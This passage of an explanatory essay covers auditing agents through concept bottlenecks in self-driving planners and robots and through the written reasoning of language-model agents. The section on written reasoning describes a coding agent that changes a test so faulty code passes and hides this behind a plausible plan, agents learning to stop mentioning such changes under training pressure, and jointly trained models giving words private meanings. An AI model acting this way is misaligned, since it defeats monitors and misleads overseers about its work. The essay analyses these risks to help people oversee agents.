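Guide Labs has not trained or tested Steerling-8B as an agent. It used a version of its instruction data that leaves out tool use, and its report mentions agents only as a future application. The model is also far less capable than today's leading models. Before instruction training, it solved 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while leading models complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

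An agent would also need different concepts. Suppose an agent deletes a folder its user wanted to keep. A display of active subjects might correctly list "file management" and "command-line tools", but it would list the same two if the user had asked for the deletion. The auditor needs a concept such as "the user has approved this", and checking whether that is true requires the whole exchange, not just the passage the model is writing.

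## Cars, robots and agents that reason in words

Nobody can list every concept that matters to an agent that edits files, drives through a city or tidies a kitchen, but such agents usually receive or produce something an auditor can read. A car may pass a list of detected objects to its planner, a robot receives a written instruction, and a language model writes out its reasoning before it acts. How much an auditor can learn from these depends on whether the decision has to go through them.

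### Cars in modules and cars trained as a whole

A conventional self-driving system is a chain of separate modules. Perception turns camera and laser data into a list of objects and lanes, prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. The list is an input bottleneck for the planner, like the drawings in ChauffeurNet. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) say in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the main advantage of this modular design is that engineers can tell which module went wrong. If the car nearly hits a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was on the list. But hand-written rules can make the car overcautious and often fail in new situations, and the system is expensive to maintain.

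An end-to-end system instead trains one network to turn sensor data into a path. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that this removes the interfaces where engineers used to test each module. When the car makes a mistake, engineers have to guess which training data to change, then retrain.

*DriveZero* (2026) describes one planner that receives structured descriptions of the scene and another that receives camera images. The two ran on different benchmarks, so their scores don't show how much performance a planner loses by receiving an object list instead of images. Good scores can also hide weaknesses. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that policies that drove well in simulation often failed to predict the movements of nearby vehicles in time when a collision was close.

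Motzkus and Bernhard looked for concepts inside GTRS, an already trained end-to-end driving model that gives each of many possible paths separate scores for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and similar criteria. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of features, only some of which are active at a time. They then named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most.

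One group of features was active when there was a car ahead. Replacing these features one at a time with their average values changed both the collision score and the traffic-light score. The researchers think the model has learned that a car close in front often means a traffic light or a junction. This is very close to the example of the car that stops at red lights because the car in front does. The result doesn't prove that GTRS would drive through a red light on an empty road. Testing that would require removing the car ahead.

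They also found that removing the rear camera's images from another model, iPAD, did not change any of its features. An auditor who had read only the list of inputs would have assumed that the rear camera affected the driving.

### Concepts for predicting human driving

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) builds a concept bottleneck from 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes. GPT-3.5 wrote some of them, and others came from people's descriptions of recorded drives. CLIP, a model that links images and text, scores how well each description matches the current camera frame. A second network receives the sequence of scores and predicts the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead. It learned from recordings and did not control a car.

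The table shows average errors, with distances in metres. The highway and city columns come from two different datasets.

| What the second stage receives | Highway steering | Highway distance | City steering | City distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed features, earlier model (GapFormer) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Unnamed CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
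| 100 concepts chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. It did worse than GapFormer in all four columns when it used all the concepts, but better in three of them when it used 100 random concepts. Some of this difference may be luck, because they tried five sizes of concept list and the city test set had only about 25 scenes.

It is also unclear how much the concepts contributed. With 48 random concepts, the average distance error in city driving was 0.02 metres, and no set of descriptions like "a pedestrian crossing" can specify a gap to within two centimetres. The second network also receives the car's past speeds, steering angles and distances to the car ahead. If a gap is closing at one metre per second and there are four readings per second, repeating the last reading gives an error of 0.25 metres. This history is a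 side channel, and it makes the copycat problem likely. The published error tables include no model that received the history without images, so readers can't use them to separate the concepts' contribution from the history's.

The concept scores can also carry information that their names don't describe. CLIP summarises an image as 512 numbers, and each score is a weighted sum of those numbers after scaling. Someone with all 643 scores can normally recover the 512 numbers, so the full concept layer probably discards almost none of the information in them. A layer of 100 concepts does discard some, but its continuous scores still allow plenty of leakage.

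In the human evaluation, three crowdworkers watched each of 50 short clips per dataset and counted how many of the three displayed concepts were correct. By majority vote, at least one concept was correct in 94% of the city clips and 90% of the highway clips. Judging by the individual ratings, only about 58% of the concepts displayed in the city clips and 52% of those in the highway clips were correct. The workers did not try to predict the steering or find a fault.

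*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025), which uses a video concept bottleneck to predict a driver's next manoeuvre, argues that methods that match video to language miss positions and directions, which are essential in driving. This may be one reason why driving concepts are hard to get right.

Other human studies of driving explanations measure people's preferences. In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared explanations from two models and chose the more useful, accurate and trustworthy one. They mostly preferred UniDrive's, but earlier studies found that people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them predict what a policy would do.

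### A concept layer in a robotaxi

The strongest evidence from a real vehicle comes from CW-Net, the Concept-Wrapper Network, which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains how it works:

1. The early part of an existing planner summarises the scene as usual.
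2. CW-Net turns this summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses these concepts to choose the car's path, and a display shows them to the people in the car.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who co-led the work, reports that the final stage acts only on the concepts and that driving performance was within 1% of that of leading systems.

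In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator thought the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display showed that the planner had actually chosen a path that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency system had applied the brakes. After seeing this, the driver was more careful around the cyclist.

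The cyclist case is a rare example of people finding that a real car did the right thing for the wrong reason. The car stopped every time, so nobody could have found the fault by counting mistakes. But a log of which system applied the brakes would also have shown that something was wrong, without using concepts.

Backup systems such as emergency braking can easily mislead an auditor. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) adds one because its learned policy often failed to brake for slow or stationary cars. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety wrappers and similar details often explain a car's behaviour as much as the main network does. An auditor therefore needs to know which part of the system acted before asking which concept caused the action.

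MIT News also reports larger online studies in which the explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do in real driving situations from Las Vegas. Neither account gives the size of the improvement, and both come from the organisations that developed CW-Net. The planner was also an older experimental version with known gaps, so there were more faults for the display to reveal than there would be with a better planner.

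The researchers call the explanations causally faithful because the final stage has to use the concepts. That supports the claim that the concept values affect the driving, but it doesn't rule out leakage. The original planner had access to much more than a list of named concepts, so training CW-Net to imitate it may have encouraged leakage. A performance difference under 1% could mean that the list is nearly complete or that the missing information leaks through the concept values. Neither account mentions a leakage test.

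### Robots that receive an instruction but don't follow it

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. An instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer" is very easy to read, but the policy may not use it.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a model without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model given instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used four-part set of simulated robot tasks.

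| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task, so the model can work out what to do from the image. In Goal, the same objects appear in different tasks, and the robot might have to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a robot would get by choosing a task at random.

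Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action reveals about the instruction once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene goes with two instructions equally often, the limit is 1 bit. If it goes with one of them 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.08 bits, so the model gains very little in training from using the instruction.

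These results show that a robot can often succeed without instructions, but a model trained with instructions might still follow them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Encoded but Not in Control* by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to ask for a different object that the robot could see and reach.

In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two also controlled real robots. One completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested object in 5.8%. For the other, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

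The models were still sensitive to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO's Goal tasks. Simple probes could also identify the requested object from the models' internal activity with high accuracy. The models therefore represented the new instruction, but it rarely determined which object the robot picked up. An auditor who finds "bottle" with a probe can't conclude from that alone that the robot is reaching for the bottle.

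In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found much the same in five models. All of them encoded the instruction, but four gave it less weight than vision whenever the scene revealed the goal. With an empty instruction, one model succeeded in 96% of Object trials but only 12% of Goal trials.

Grant and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the robot faced another. By their measure, the robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on nothing or on whatever was there. Activity that seems to represent "pick up the block" may therefore represent something closer to "go to this spot".

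Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The models' predicted movements changed a lot when the instruction was empty or reversed a direction, such as "left" for "right", but much less when it named an object that wasn't there. This is compatible with the other studies, because Wulff and Cangelosi measured whether language affected the predicted movements, not whether the robot followed the instruction. For cars, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that passengers' instructions measurably changed the planned path, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

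Training can strengthen the link between instructions and actions. The LangForce method rewards the model when its internal summary of the planned action helps identify the instruction. This raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on a simulated test unlike the training data.

Engineers can also manipulate concepts inside the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) switched on groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". The "fast" groups made a simulated arm move about 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. This is good evidence that these neurons can influence movement, but the model isn't forced to use them, so other influences remain possible.

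### Reasoning that the model writes down

Language model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor can read this text, and it may contain the concept they need, such as "the user has not approved this". The reasoning also looks like a bottleneck, because the action comes after it.

But nothing makes the decision depend on it. Let x be everything the agent has read and r the reasoning it has written. If the reasoning were a true bottleneck, the action would be

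a = f(r)

In an ordinary language model, it is

a = f(x, r)

The whole input is therefore a side channel. The model can also work things out in its layers without writing them down. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a program, so it changes the test to make the faulty program pass. It may write "I'll change the test", which a monitor can catch, or it may write a sensible-looking plan that doesn't mention the change.

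Designers could enforce the bottleneck by having a separate model choose the action from the written reasoning alone. The reasoning would then have to contain everything the task requires, including any relevant code. Leakage could also return, because two models trained together could learn to give ordinary-looking words private meanings.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers penalise the coding agent whenever its reasoning mentions changing a test, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing fewer tests or by no longer mentioning the changes. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened. Joint training can similarly distort the values in a concept layer.

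Better models may also need to write less, if they can do more of their reasoning in their layers. Their written reasoning would then be less complete, even if nobody trained them to hide anything. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

An auditor can still edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. If the action changes, the text influenced it. If the action stays the same, the model may have relied on its input instead, or the edit may have left enough of the original argument in place.

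### Which audit tests people have tried

Of the capable agents described here, only the CW-Net car has a concept layer that its final decision must use. In a larger study, people tried one of the five audit tests on it, predicting what the car would do, and the explanations helped.

The evidence on finding wrong reasons comes from individual cases. The cyclist test is one, but it doesn't show how often people would find such faults or whether they would find fewer without the display. Researchers have also looked for wrong reasons in ChauffeurNet and PlanT 2.0, which are planners with input bottlenecks, by changing one object at a time. They ran those tests in simulation and on their own systems.

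The only evidence on whether people notice mistakes in time is the safety driver's extra caution. Tomov writes that the display helped the researchers resolve the stops near the traffic cone, but gives no figures from before and after the fix.

Nobody has reported ruling out undeclared reliance in any of these agents. Researchers could start testing for it in CW-Net by replaying recorded drives, rounding the concept values to yes or no, and counting how often the planned path changes.
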